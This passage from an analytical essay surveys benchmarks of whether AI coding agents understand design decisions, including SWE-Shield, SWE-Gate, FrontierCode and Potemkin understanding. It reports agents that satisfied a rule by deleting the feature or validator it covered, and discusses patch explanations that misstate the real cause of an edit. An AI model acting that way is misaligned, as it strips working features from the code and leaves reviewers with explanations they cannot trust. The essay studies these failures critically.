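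Sapunov calls the work preliminary. Each model had one run per codebase, all three codebases share one architecture and one language, and newer models have since replaced all six. The experiment also tests only description, and does not yet test whether an agent can revise its map after a change or use it to do a task. In a blog post about the project, *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, Sapunov proposes adding outdated design documents to see how agents handle contradictions between documents and code. This test would be much closer to what a maintainer of the pump faces.

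### Questions that developers asked

A generated codebase has no history of design debates or regretted decisions, and its "purposes" come from a template. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 500 real questions from GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to many open-source projects, all from threads with an accepted answer. The 50 projects average about 380,000 lines of code, and all began in 2024 or later, which lowers the chance that a model learned the answers in training. Human reviewers discarded more than half of the candidate questions they reviewed, mostly because answering them didn't require knowing the project.

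A language model grades each answer against a checklist of up to four facts from the accepted answer. The facts are worth nine points and clarity is worth one. Of 20 models, all running in the same agent software, GPT-5.2 scored highest at 62.7%. It earned 84.7% of the points for clarity and 60.3% of those for facts, and it answered only 26% of the questions completely. Every model scored higher on clarity than on facts, so a reader who judges an explanation by how well it reads will overrate it.

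Graders make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues compared the checklist with the more common method, in which a model gives an answer an overall rating. GPT-5.2 scored 91.3% by overall rating and 76.3% by checklist. One answer from Claude Opus 4.5 received an overall rating of 50% in one run and 90% in another, because the judge counted the same claim as an error in one run and as a helpful elaboration in the other. The checklist is still the better of the two methods, but it is biased towards answers that agree with whatever the maintainer wrote, so a correct answer that takes a different approach can lose points.

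One of their failures is close to what Naur had in mind. A Windows user asked whether a project could add a setting for where it saves its logs. The user was getting an error because the program tried to create a symbolic link (a pointer to another file), which Windows allows only with special privileges. GPT-5.2 wrote a detailed plan for the new setting, but the user would have hit the same error wherever the logs were saved. The maintainer's answer was to copy the file instead of linking to it. GPT-5.2 found the right part of the code but took the request literally, and didn't connect the code or the request to the problem on the user's computer.

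Yang and colleagues call this habit of proposing code before understanding the system "edit bias". It accounted for 10% to 24% of the failures in low-scoring answers from three leading models. Misreading code that the model had found was more common, at 33% on average. References to things that don't exist made up only about 4%, so a developer who checked these answers for made-up function names would miss nearly all the errors.

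### Questions that ask why

RepoProbe includes both "how" and "why" questions, but Yang and colleagues group them by subject, so there is no separate score for the "why" questions. Average scores for architecture, business logic and implementation details all fall between 51% and 54%.

Other benchmarks separate "what" questions from "why" questions. *SWE-QA* (2025) has 48 questions per project, divided equally among what, why, where and how. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) uses similar categories, and five leading models averaged 36.8 on its "why" questions and 36.9 on "what", on the benchmark's own scale. They averaged slightly higher, 38.5, on questions specifically about design rationale. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has 528 questions about ten well-known Python projects, and 132 of them ask why. With all comments and documentation removed, four models averaged 0.837 out of 1 on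 "why" and 0.860 on "what".

In these results, questions about reasons are hardly any harder for models than questions about facts, but the Microsoft developers whom LaToza and colleagues surveyed found reasons much harder. The difference probably comes from which reasons get into a benchmark, because a question can't be graded without a known answer. Zhang and colleagues went further and used a model to remove from each reference answer anything that the code alone did not support, which would have excluded the reason for the pump's second dose check. The remaining reasons are ones a careful reader can infer from the code, such as that a check guards against empty input.

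Zhang and colleagues also asked the models the questions without giving them access to the projects. "Why" questions then scored highest, at 0.536 against 0.484 for "what" questions. They take this as a sign that models memorise design rationale more than other facts. The models may remember famous projects, but it may also be that reasons are easier to guess than details, because programs of the same kind tend to make the same choices for the same reasons. One of their sample questions is why a database library delays running a query until someone needs the result, and anyone who has used a few such libraries could give a sensible answer. With a private codebase, a model has no memory of the project to draw on but can still guess, and its guesses will fail where the design departs from the usual one for a reason specific to that project.

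A further 100 questions needed information from the documentation. The models averaged 0.931 with the documentation and 0.860 without it. The second score is surprisingly high for answers that the code supposedly does not contain. Some of this is again memory or guesswork, since the models reached 0.629 when given only the question. The scoring also raises the result, because a third of the marks are for naming specific files and functions, and every model got nearly all of those once it could see the code. No human checked the questions or the grades, so the small differences between categories are less reliable than the large ones between conditions.

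### Finding reasons in the project's records

Reasons that the code doesn't reveal may still be in a bug report or an old discussion. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this material exists and whether models can identify it. They started from an earlier taxonomy that divides the rationale for a code change into 15 components. They dropped five that can be read from the version history, such as who made the change and when, and one that overlapped too much with another. Two annotators then searched for the other nine in the code comments, bug reports, review discussions and other records of 63 changes to five open-source Java projects.

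The reasons for one of the changes, to a networking library called OkHttp, are scattered across several places. According to the attached message, the change drops support for a protocol feature. A comment in the code mentions a concurrency bug in a version of Android, and two bug reports describe the resulting crashes and the workarounds people had considered. A maintainer who read only the message would know what the change did but not whether it was safe to reverse.

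Sun and colleagues then built Argus, a tool that uses a language model to label the sentences in these records that state a goal, a need or a rejected alternative. The table shows how often the records contained each component and how well Argus found the relevant sentences in 50 changes not used to develop it.

| Component of the rationale | Changes that document it (of 63) | Recall | Precision |
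|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (what the change should achieve) | 61 | 95.5% | 76.6% |
| Need (why anyone wanted it) | 34 | 91.1% | 39.2% |
| Alternatives considered but not used | 9 | 80.0% | 15.4% |
| Alternative selected | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| Validation | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Side effects | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Maturity of the change | 1 | not tested | not tested |
| Constraints | 0 | not tested | not tested |
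| Dependencies | 0 | not tested | not tested |

Nearly every change had a recorded goal, but a goal is closer to "what" than to "why". Even a perfect reader of the available records would have found no stated need for 29 of the 63 changes. No change had a recorded constraint, which is discouraging even though "constraints" in this taxonomy means limits on how developers could make the change itself, a narrower category than design constraints on later work. These were popular projects with public discussions, but the sample left out chats and mailing lists, where some of the missing reasons may be.

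Argus missed few of the reasons that were there, but it also reported many that weren't. It wrongly labelled about three sentences as needs for every two it labelled correctly, and 44 of its 52 labels for alternatives were wrong. It often mistook a description of a problem near the change for the motive behind the change. In other cases it reported an alternative because it saw the word "workaround", although the next sentence in the discussion ruled that out. These errors carried over into the summaries Argus wrote for developers. Only five of the 50 changes had any alternatives on record, and Argus made some up for nine others.

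Newer models did not fix this. Argus runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and made 155 false identifications. With the same instructions, GPT-5.2 made 224 and Gemini 3 Flash made 402, while all three found nearly the same number of real ones. After Sun and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suit each model, GPT-5.2 made 146 and Gemini 3 Flash made 339, so here too the wording of the instructions accounts for a good part of the apparent difference in ability. They suggest that a stronger reasoner may read too much into background remarks. For the pump, this would mean taking a bug report about nurses' typing errors as the reason for the check in the motor driver. That explanation is plausible and based on a real document, and it would lead the next maintainer to conclude that the interface check is enough.

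### Explaining a concept and using it

Giving the right reason for the second check may not be good evidence that a model will respect it. Most people would make that inference about a human engineer, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it fails for models, and they give a formal account of why.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so an examiner can choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that a person would answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation were *f*\*. This test depends on knowing which misunderstandings are possible. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does,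 it can pass the keystone while its *f* differs from *f*\* on other examples. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to apply concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. The published failure rate for judging whether an example was valid is 0.55, but this is double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing scores 1. The models got a little over a quarter of these questions wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

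The result fits Ryle's distinction, but that fit undermines part of the argument. If people, like Ryle's soldier and Kuhn's students, can also define things they cannot use, then a correct definition was never a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that nobody who understood the concept would make the mistakes the models make. They give examples, but they did not give people the same tasks and count their mistakes. They also tested a stricter keystone that required several correct uses as well as the definition, and it predicted later success only slightly better than the definition alone.

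A separate test is harder to dismiss because it compares each model only with itself. The model produces an example of a concept (or a deliberate non-example), then judges its own output in a fresh query. On a scale where 0 is full agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so their judgments contradicted about three in ten of their own examples. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did much better, at 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 also had one of the highest failure rates on the editing task, so a model can evidently agree with itself and still be wrong.

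These models are all old now, and none of the 32 concepts concerns software, so the rates are weak evidence about a current coding agent. The warning about method holds up better. A correct explanation of the pump's checks predicts a safe edit only if correct explanations and safe edits are correlated in that kind of model. Someone has to establish that by watching the model edit, just as Naur would have asked to watch a programmer.

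### Whether an explanation gives the real cause

Coding agents usually explain their patches, and reviewers rely on those explanations when deciding what to accept. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to make the edit. An explanation can be true of the program without being faithful. For example, an agent might add the children's limit to both of the pump's checks and write that it kept them separate so that one fault cannot defeat both. This would be true of the program, but the agent might have kept them separate because it always makes the smallest edit, and added the reason afterwards from general knowledge of medical devices. If the smallest edit on the next request is to merge the checks, the agent would merge them despite its stated reason, and the patient would lose the protection of separate checks.

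The agent's log does not settle the question. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026), a study of 408 such logs, points out that a log records what an agent did but does not by itself show why it chose those actions or which evidence it trusted. The reasoning in a log is more text from the same model, so it needs checking as much as the final explanation does.

A reason that the model writes down can influence an edit only if it comes before the edit and is still in the context, although a reason written afterward may come from the same knowledge as the edit. In Sapunov's experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex drew much worse maps when it lost access to its earlier ones, which shows that what a model wrote earlier does influence its later work, at least for this model. A reviewer therefore has slightly better grounds for trusting a plan that the agent wrote first and then followed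 than an explanation it wrote afterward, though the agent may have followed the plan for other reasons.

The experiment with two copies of the pump's repository would be a firmer check if the experimenter also collected the agent's explanations. Suppose the agent cites single faults in copy A and leftover code in copy B, yet keeps the checks separate equally often in both. The background material then affects its explanations but not its edits, and a reviewer who read only the explanations would think it had understood. If instead the edits differ between the copies and the explanations never mention the reason, the agent is using knowledge that it does not report. Questions alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the evidence is in the patches.

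## Tests of whether passing patches respect unwritten design decisions

To check a patch against a design decision that nobody wrote into the code or the documentation, an experimenter first has to find the decision, and code review is a good place to look. In most open-source projects, contributors propose changes as pull requests, and maintainers comment on them before merging them into the codebase. If a change breaks a decision that the contributor didn't know about, a maintainer may state the decision in a comment, sometimes with the reason. The comment stays with the pull request, where later contributors are unlikely to see it.

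### Design constraints recovered from code review

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, built the SWE-Shield benchmark from such comments. They used a language model to extract reviewers' suggestions from each review discussion, six comments at a time. Comparing the code before and after each comment showed whether the contributor had adopted the suggestion. The model then grouped suggestions about the same problem and combined them into design constraints. Each constraint describes a problem, one or more acceptable ways to handle it with the reviewers' reasons, and when each one applies.

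This produced 10,885 constraints. Two developers checked a sample of 374 and judged 90.4% valid. Yu and colleagues then linked constraints to issues (bug reports and feature requests) from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger changes. Some constraints came from the review of the pull request that resolved the issue, and others came from elsewhere in the project's history and resembled decisions in the merged fix. Annotators reviewed all 2,458 links and kept 1,787, covering 495 issues in six projects.

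One of the issues concerns duplicate results from database queries in Django, a framework for building websites. An early patch removed the duplicates by calling distinct(). It passed every test and Django's developers accepted it quickly, but they later reverted it because distinct() didn't handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers of a new pull request compared three solutions and chose Exists(). When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to a coding agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent also used distinct(), and its patch counted as a success on SWE-bench.

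Another test, run on PostgreSQL, would have been enough in the Django example, although, as with the pump, only someone who already knows about the problem is likely to think of the test. Other constraints don't affect behaviour. For example, a project may want contributors to reuse an existing function instead of rewriting its logic. Both versions produce the same output, so no test of the output can distinguish them.

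### How often passing patches break constraints

Three language models decided by majority vote whether each patch satisfied each constraint, violated it, or made a change the constraint didn't cover. A patch counts as satisfying the design if at least one constraint applies to it and it satisfies every constraint that applies.

On the issues from SWE-bench Verified, three agents passed the tests for 70% to 77% of issues, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied the design. On the harder issues from SWE-bench Pro, Yu and colleagues ran four models in the same agent software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate, at 43%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, at 13%. Their design scores were much closer, at 50% and 42%.

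To find out whether passing the tests says anything about design, Yu and colleagues used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two classifications go together, from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). For the agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Satisfied the design | Did not | Total | Share that satisfied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 84 | 103 | 187 | 45% |
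| Failed the tests | 20 | 36 | 56 | 36% |
| All patches | 104 | 139 | 243 | 43% |

With two rows and two columns, V is the difference between the products of the diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

V = |84 × 36 − 103 × 20| / √(187 × 56 × 104 × 139) = 964 / 12,304 ≈ 0.08

V would be 1 if every passing patch and no failing patch had satisfied the design. Yu and colleagues report a value of 0.07 after a standard correction for small samples. The highest value among the seven combinations of agent and model was 0.12. Knowing that one of these patches passed the tests raises the probability that it satisfies the design from 43% to 45%.

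The "Did not" column includes 51 patches to which no constraint applied. Yu and colleagues write that they excluded such patches from the calculation, but their published V matches the value calculated with them included. Only 88 patches violated a constraint, and at most 36 of those had failed the tests, so between 52 and 88 of the 187 passing patches (28% to 47%) violated at least one constraint.

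Passing the tests and satisfying the design may still be related despite a V this small, because mistakes by the judge and tests that reject correct patches both make any real association look weaker. In six of the seven combinations, passing patches were slightly more likely than failing ones to satisfy the design, so a weak association is more plausible than none. It is still far too weak for test results to replace checking the design.

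### Not knowing a decision and not acting on it

An agent may break a constraint because it never learned of the underlying decision, or because it knew of the decision but failed to apply it. Better documentation would help only in the first case.

Yu and colleagues tested whether agents violate design constraints only because they don't know them. After each agent's first patch, they gave it the constraints for its issue and asked it to revise. The share of patches with a violation fell only from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it stayed above 30% for every model, which suggests that ignorance was not the only cause. All the models except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests after revising. In one case, the constraint required an agent to use the project's existing minimum and maximum functions. The revised patch took account of them but still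 fell back on its own version in some situations.

At face value, most of the violations were failures to act on a known decision, but the size of that share is uncertain because a language model judged the patches. Human experts agreed with its judgments in 80.8% of a sample, and one false report of a violation is enough to mark a whole patch as violating. If the judge wrongly reported 5% of satisfied constraints as broken, and four constraints applied to each patch, it would mark 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of fully compliant patches as violating. The true rate of such errors is unknown, so some of the remaining 30% may be judging errors. The agents were also revising finished patches, and might have done better if they had been given the constraints from the start.

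Wynter (2026) got a very different result when telling agents about project rules. *Fixed or Deleted?* describes 31 defects that Wynter planted in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Others broke a project convention or an architecture rule, such as one forbidding data-storage code from depending on web-page code. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times. In one condition, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems. In the other, a commercial checker called CodeAssure reported where a rule was broken and what the repair should achieve. Wynter scored the results with patterns written in advance for each defect, without a language-model judge.

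The table shows the number of runs in which the defect was gone and the files added by the pull request were still there. It leaves out pull requests with several defects.

| Model | Visible in the code (15 runs): alone / with checker | Convention (40 runs): alone / with checker | Architecture rule (45 runs): alone / with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 / 11 | 11 / 38 | 5 / 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 15 / 15 | 20 / 40 | 19 / 41 |
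| Fable 5.1 | 14 / 15 | 21 / 40 | 13 / 45 |

Working alone, the models fixed almost every problem visible in the code but missed most violations of architecture rules, even though some projects had context files that stated some of the rules. Once the checker pointed out the violations, Fable 5.1 fixed every one. By Wynter's stricter measure, which also required the code to compile and keep its feature, Fable's repair rate over all 25 pull requests rose from 45% to 93%.

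Newer models, smaller defects and the second attempt that Wynter's agents got with the checker may each explain part of the contrast with SWE-Shield. But SWE-Shield's agents also had a different kind of help, a general constraint with conditions, and had to work out whether and where it applied, while Wynter's agents received the location of a violation. The checker had therefore already done the part that Naur thought no rule could do. The two results suggest that agents have more trouble recognising where a decision applies than making the repair. The evidence is limited, because Wynter works for the company that makes the checker, and the checker was set up with the types of rule that the planted defects broke.

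### Executable tests instead of a judge

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language-model judge with tests that anyone can run. The benchmark has 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. For each task, He and colleagues took a requirement from a real review comment, found another project where it would make sense, and planted a bug there. One set of hidden tests checks whether the agent fixed the bug, and another checks whether its patch meets the requirement. Each task also has two reference patches, one that fixes the bug but breaks the requirement and one that fixes the bug and meets the requirement. These show that fixing the bug does not guarantee meeting the requirement, and that a single patch can do both.

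In one task, a function for exporting tables accepts a data type it can't store, and the agent has to make it raise an error instead. The review requirement is that the error message name the type. The constraint test exports a column of complex numbers and checks that the message contains "complex128". An agent that raises an error without naming the type passes the bug-fix test but fails this one.

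He and colleagues ran four models with the requirement in the instructions, and again without it.

| Model | Patches that fixed the bug, requirement stated | Share of these that met the requirement | Same share, requirement not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 70.5% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 64.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 64.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 46.4% | 20.8% |

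When the requirement was stated, 644 patches fixed the bug, but 221 of them (34%) broke the requirement. No judge scored these patches, so unreliable judging can't fully explain the gap between passing tests and respecting constraints. Stating the requirement helped every model, but the compliance rates with and without it come from different sets of successful patches, with one run per task in each condition. The share of all tasks in which GPT-5.5 both fixed the bug and met the requirement is a steadier measure, and it rose from 41.3% to 52.8% when the requirement was stated.

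The last column shows that the three stronger models met more than half of the requirements without being told about them. They can't have recovered these decisions from the project's history, because each requirement came from another project. Following general good practice, such as writing informative error messages, would be enough to meet them. GPT-5.5 was least reliable on requirements that reach beyond the reported failure, such as applying a fix to related cases (63%) or releasing resources properly (62.5%). It did best on keeping a missing value distinct from an empty one (81.6%).

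### Following a rule and knowing its reason

SWE-Gate measures whether an agent obeys a rule, but Naur also required understanding the reason for it. A maintainer who knows only the rule can follow it in the cases its author had in mind. The maintainer needs to know the reason when a change could satisfy the rule's wording and still defeat its purpose.

Suppose the infusion pump's manufacturer writes down a rule that the interface and the motor driver must not share code for checking the maximum rate. An agent could obey the rule by deleting the motor driver's check, since the two components would then share no checking code. A programmer who knew that the checks guard against single faults would immediately see that deleting one is worse than sharing code.

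Wynter's agents often did something similar. Working alone, Fable 5.1 eliminated the defect by deleting the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 31 and Haiku 4.5 in 13. A score based only on whether the defect was gone would have credited Fable 5.1 with 80% instead of 45%. In two of the Python pull requests, the rule barred code that describes the form of the data from importing service-layer code. Some repairs met the rule by deleting the validator that needed the import, so the program no longer checked that data. The checker normally warns an agent when a file has disappeared. With that warning turned off, Fable 5.1 deleted the feature in 17 runs, compared with none when the warning was on.

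The instructions partly excuse the deletions, because they told the agents to fix any problems the pull request introduced and to keep the change minimal, and deletion does both. But on five pull requests without any defect, Fable 5.1 edited the code in 20 of 25 runs and removed the feature in the other five. An agent that understood why the code was there should have left at least some of these pull requests unchanged.

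*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey a wider set of stated constraints, mostly about how to carry out the work. A typical instruction might limit which files the agent may change, tell it to reproduce a bug before fixing it, and ask for a report of the commands it ran. Over 358 tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding agent called Cline, met 70.1% of the individual constraints. It met every item on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. This is better than it sounds, because a task has 9.6 items on average. If the system had passed each item independently with its overall probability of 69%, it would have met every item in about 3% of tasks.

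Average compliance across 14 combinations of model and agent software varied by type of constraint. It was 72% for dependencies and builds, 69% for security and dangerous operations, 50% for workflow, and 41% for reporting. Zhu and colleagues point out that the easier types are often prohibitions, which an agent can satisfy by being cautious. Such compliance is weak evidence that the agent knows the reason for a constraint.

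A project could try to avoid the problem by turning every correction into a test. Castle and Rubeck (2026) demonstrate the limits of this on a small scale in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*. They used GPT-5.4-mini to build three versions of an invented application, and each passed all eight cases that a person had approved. The version built by replaying the approved examples alone passed 14 of 21 further cases that the model had not seen. The other two, which also drew on a written account of the rules behind the examples, passed 16 and 17. With one model and one application, the difference of two or three cases may be chance. But the failures on new cases show that a program can match every recorded correction without following the rules that the corrections were meant to teach.

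SWE-Shield comes closer to testing whether an agent uses the reason for a design decision, because its constraints include the reviewers' rationale and the conditions under which it holds. But Yu and colleagues did not change the reason while keeping the code the same, as the experiment with two copies of the pump's repository would, so satisfying a constraint doesn't show that the agent used the reason.

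### Grading by whether a maintainer would merge the patch

SWE-bench Verified was once the usual way to compare coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had introduced it in 2024, said that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could reflect memory. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions.

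Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026) object that such benchmarks test only whether the code works, and that detailed task descriptions leave the agent little to infer. They also cite experiments by the evaluation group METR in which high-scoring models often wrote patches that maintainers would not have accepted. Lu and colleagues were launching a competing benchmark, but their objection to testing only correctness agrees with the results of SWE-Shield and SWE-Gate.

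These problems affect SWE-Shield too, since about half of its issues come from SWE-bench Verified. If models remembered some of the solutions, the pass rates of 70% to 77% are too high. But memory would not explain the poor design scores, because a model that reproduced the merged fix would reproduce its design as well.

FrontierCode, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues launched, comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It grades patches by whether a maintainer would merge them. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Tests check some criteria, and a language model grades others, such as whether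 the code follows the project's conventions.

In one task, the agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and wrote the rest directly to the error stream, where LOG_WARNING also wrote. The output is correct. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. This clearly illustrates Naur's distinction between changes that work equally well now and changes that fit the design.

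Version 2.0, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and more blockers. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it also puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer, such as fixing the same bug in similar code nearby. The table compares five of the models on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
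| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A patch with no blocking fault can still lose points for quality, so this average is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The share that clears every blocker is at least as high, and probably higher.

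The weaker models lost far more ground on the new version than the two leaders did. This might be because inferring unstated requirements separates models more than following instructions does, but the tasks also became larger, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's own model, SWE-2, scored within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1. SWE-2 looks much weaker on the later version, which is some reassurance that Cognition did not design the benchmark around its own product. Lu and colleagues did not plan to publish the original tasks, which keeps the tasks out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria.

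FrontierCode's criteria are written by maintainers who have the theory of their projects, so the benchmark is close to the review that Naur's group A gave to group B. Its single score is less helpful for judging whether a model has a theory, because a zero may mean that the patch ignored a design decision, had an ordinary bug, or was too slow.

### Comparison with human newcomers

Programmers who are new to a project break its unwritten rules too. People wrote and accepted the distinct() patch in Django. He and colleagues describe a pull request to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The contributor's first version would have broken code that relied on an existing public interface, and the contributor switched to a compatible design after a reviewer suggested one.

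SWE-Shield contains many more such cases. Yu and colleagues' software marked a reviewer's suggestion as adopted only if the code went against it before the comment and followed it afterwards. Each adopted suggestion therefore records someone's first attempt falling short. These records don't give a failure rate, though, because they leave out pull requests that needed no correction.

Reviewers don't catch everything either. Yu and colleagues found that some patches that developers had merged did not fully follow the relevant constraints, but they don't say how many. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle cases that the merged code had missed, so some accepted human patches would probably not get full marks on the benchmark.

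None of this work provides a human baseline. Cognition's researchers solved a random sample of the original FrontierCode tasks themselves to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair, but their announcement doesn't include their scores. SWE-Shield, SWE-Gate and Wynter's experiment measured only agents.

A fair comparison would give the same issues to experienced programmers who had never worked on the project, and grade their first patches before any review. It should also include maintainers who know the project well, to measure how many violations occur even when the programmer has the theory, and how many come from the judge's errors or doubtful constraints. If the newcomers broke about as many constraints as the agents, and the maintainers broke far fewer, SWE-Shield's results would mostly reflect unfamiliarity with the project. If the newcomers did much better than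 the agents with the same code and documents, the agents would be missing something competent readers can work out.

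## Tests with new requirements and long sequences of changes

In SWE-Shield, a reviewer had already stated each design constraint at least once. An unforeseen requirement is a harder test, because no review comment, stored patch or existing test indicates the right change. It is also the test closest to Naur's idea of a living program, whose programmers can respond intelligently to new requests. Such a requirement can reveal differences between designs that behaved the same until then, such as an infusion pump with two independent dose checks and one with a single merged check.

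### Taxi routes and detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a game that shows a correct next move can prove little. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns until it is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full. Only a long run of further moves reveals that the program keeps no record of the game.

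Their main experiment uses the streets of Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between such points, and wrote each route as a sequence of turns. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next turn. The networks never saw a map. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks through the city.

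All the models gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. The table shows the share of trips whose directions stayed valid.

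| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A driver who knew the city could easily handle a detour at one turn in a hundred. The models trained on shortest routes had learned good routes but had not learned the streets well enough to reroute around a detour. The random-walk model did far better, but it was also much larger and had about 30 times as many training routes as the shortest-route model, so the type of route may not be the only reason.

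Vafa and colleagues also devised two tests that carry over to software. Their compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes routes to different places and checks whether the model allows different continuations. The random-walk model was nearly perfect on distinction but scored only 0.50 out of 1 on compression. The map they drew from its directions had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the street map.

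That conclusion was too strong for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to represent a neighbouring intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn from there. The model had a faithful map, and it made illegal turns because it lost track of its position. This often happened late in a long ride when it was still far from the destination, a situation almost absent from its training data. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. In the model trained on shortest routes, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections that reliably, so its failures on the detours did reflect a poor map.

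A coding agent that breaks a design constraint late in a long session may never have understood the constraint, or it may have lost track of which part of the design it was editing. A failed behavioural test does not distinguish between these two explanations.

### The same next moves from different states

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it briefly on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. When the researchers looked for the formula that best fitted the model's answers on each of five samples of solar systems, they got five different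 formulas, all nonsensical.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well but transfer badly. Models trained on game records tended to treat two different boards as the same when the same moves were legal on both. Merging the boards this way doesn't make predictions of the next legal move any worse. Similarly, two repositories with identical code but different design rationales pass the same tests. If a model has learned mainly to produce passing patches, its training may have done little to make it distinguish them.

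However, the orbit result depends on how the model was trained. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the earlier model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and learned this poorly. When they supplied continuous coordinates, added noise during training and limited a transformer to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces. With a long history of positions, it fitted ellipses instead, as Kepler had.

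Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model has learned the structure behind them, but these experiments don't show that a model can't learn it. The experiments are also quite different from software maintenance. The taxi and orbit models each learned one small world from scratch, whereas a coding agent already has broad training and reads the codebase as it works.

### Agents that extend their own code

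*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep building on their own design decisions. In each of its 36 problems, the agent starts from an empty directory, writes a program from a specification, and extends it as the specification grows. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure. Each checkpoint runs in a new session with only the files carried over, and the agent never sees the tests.

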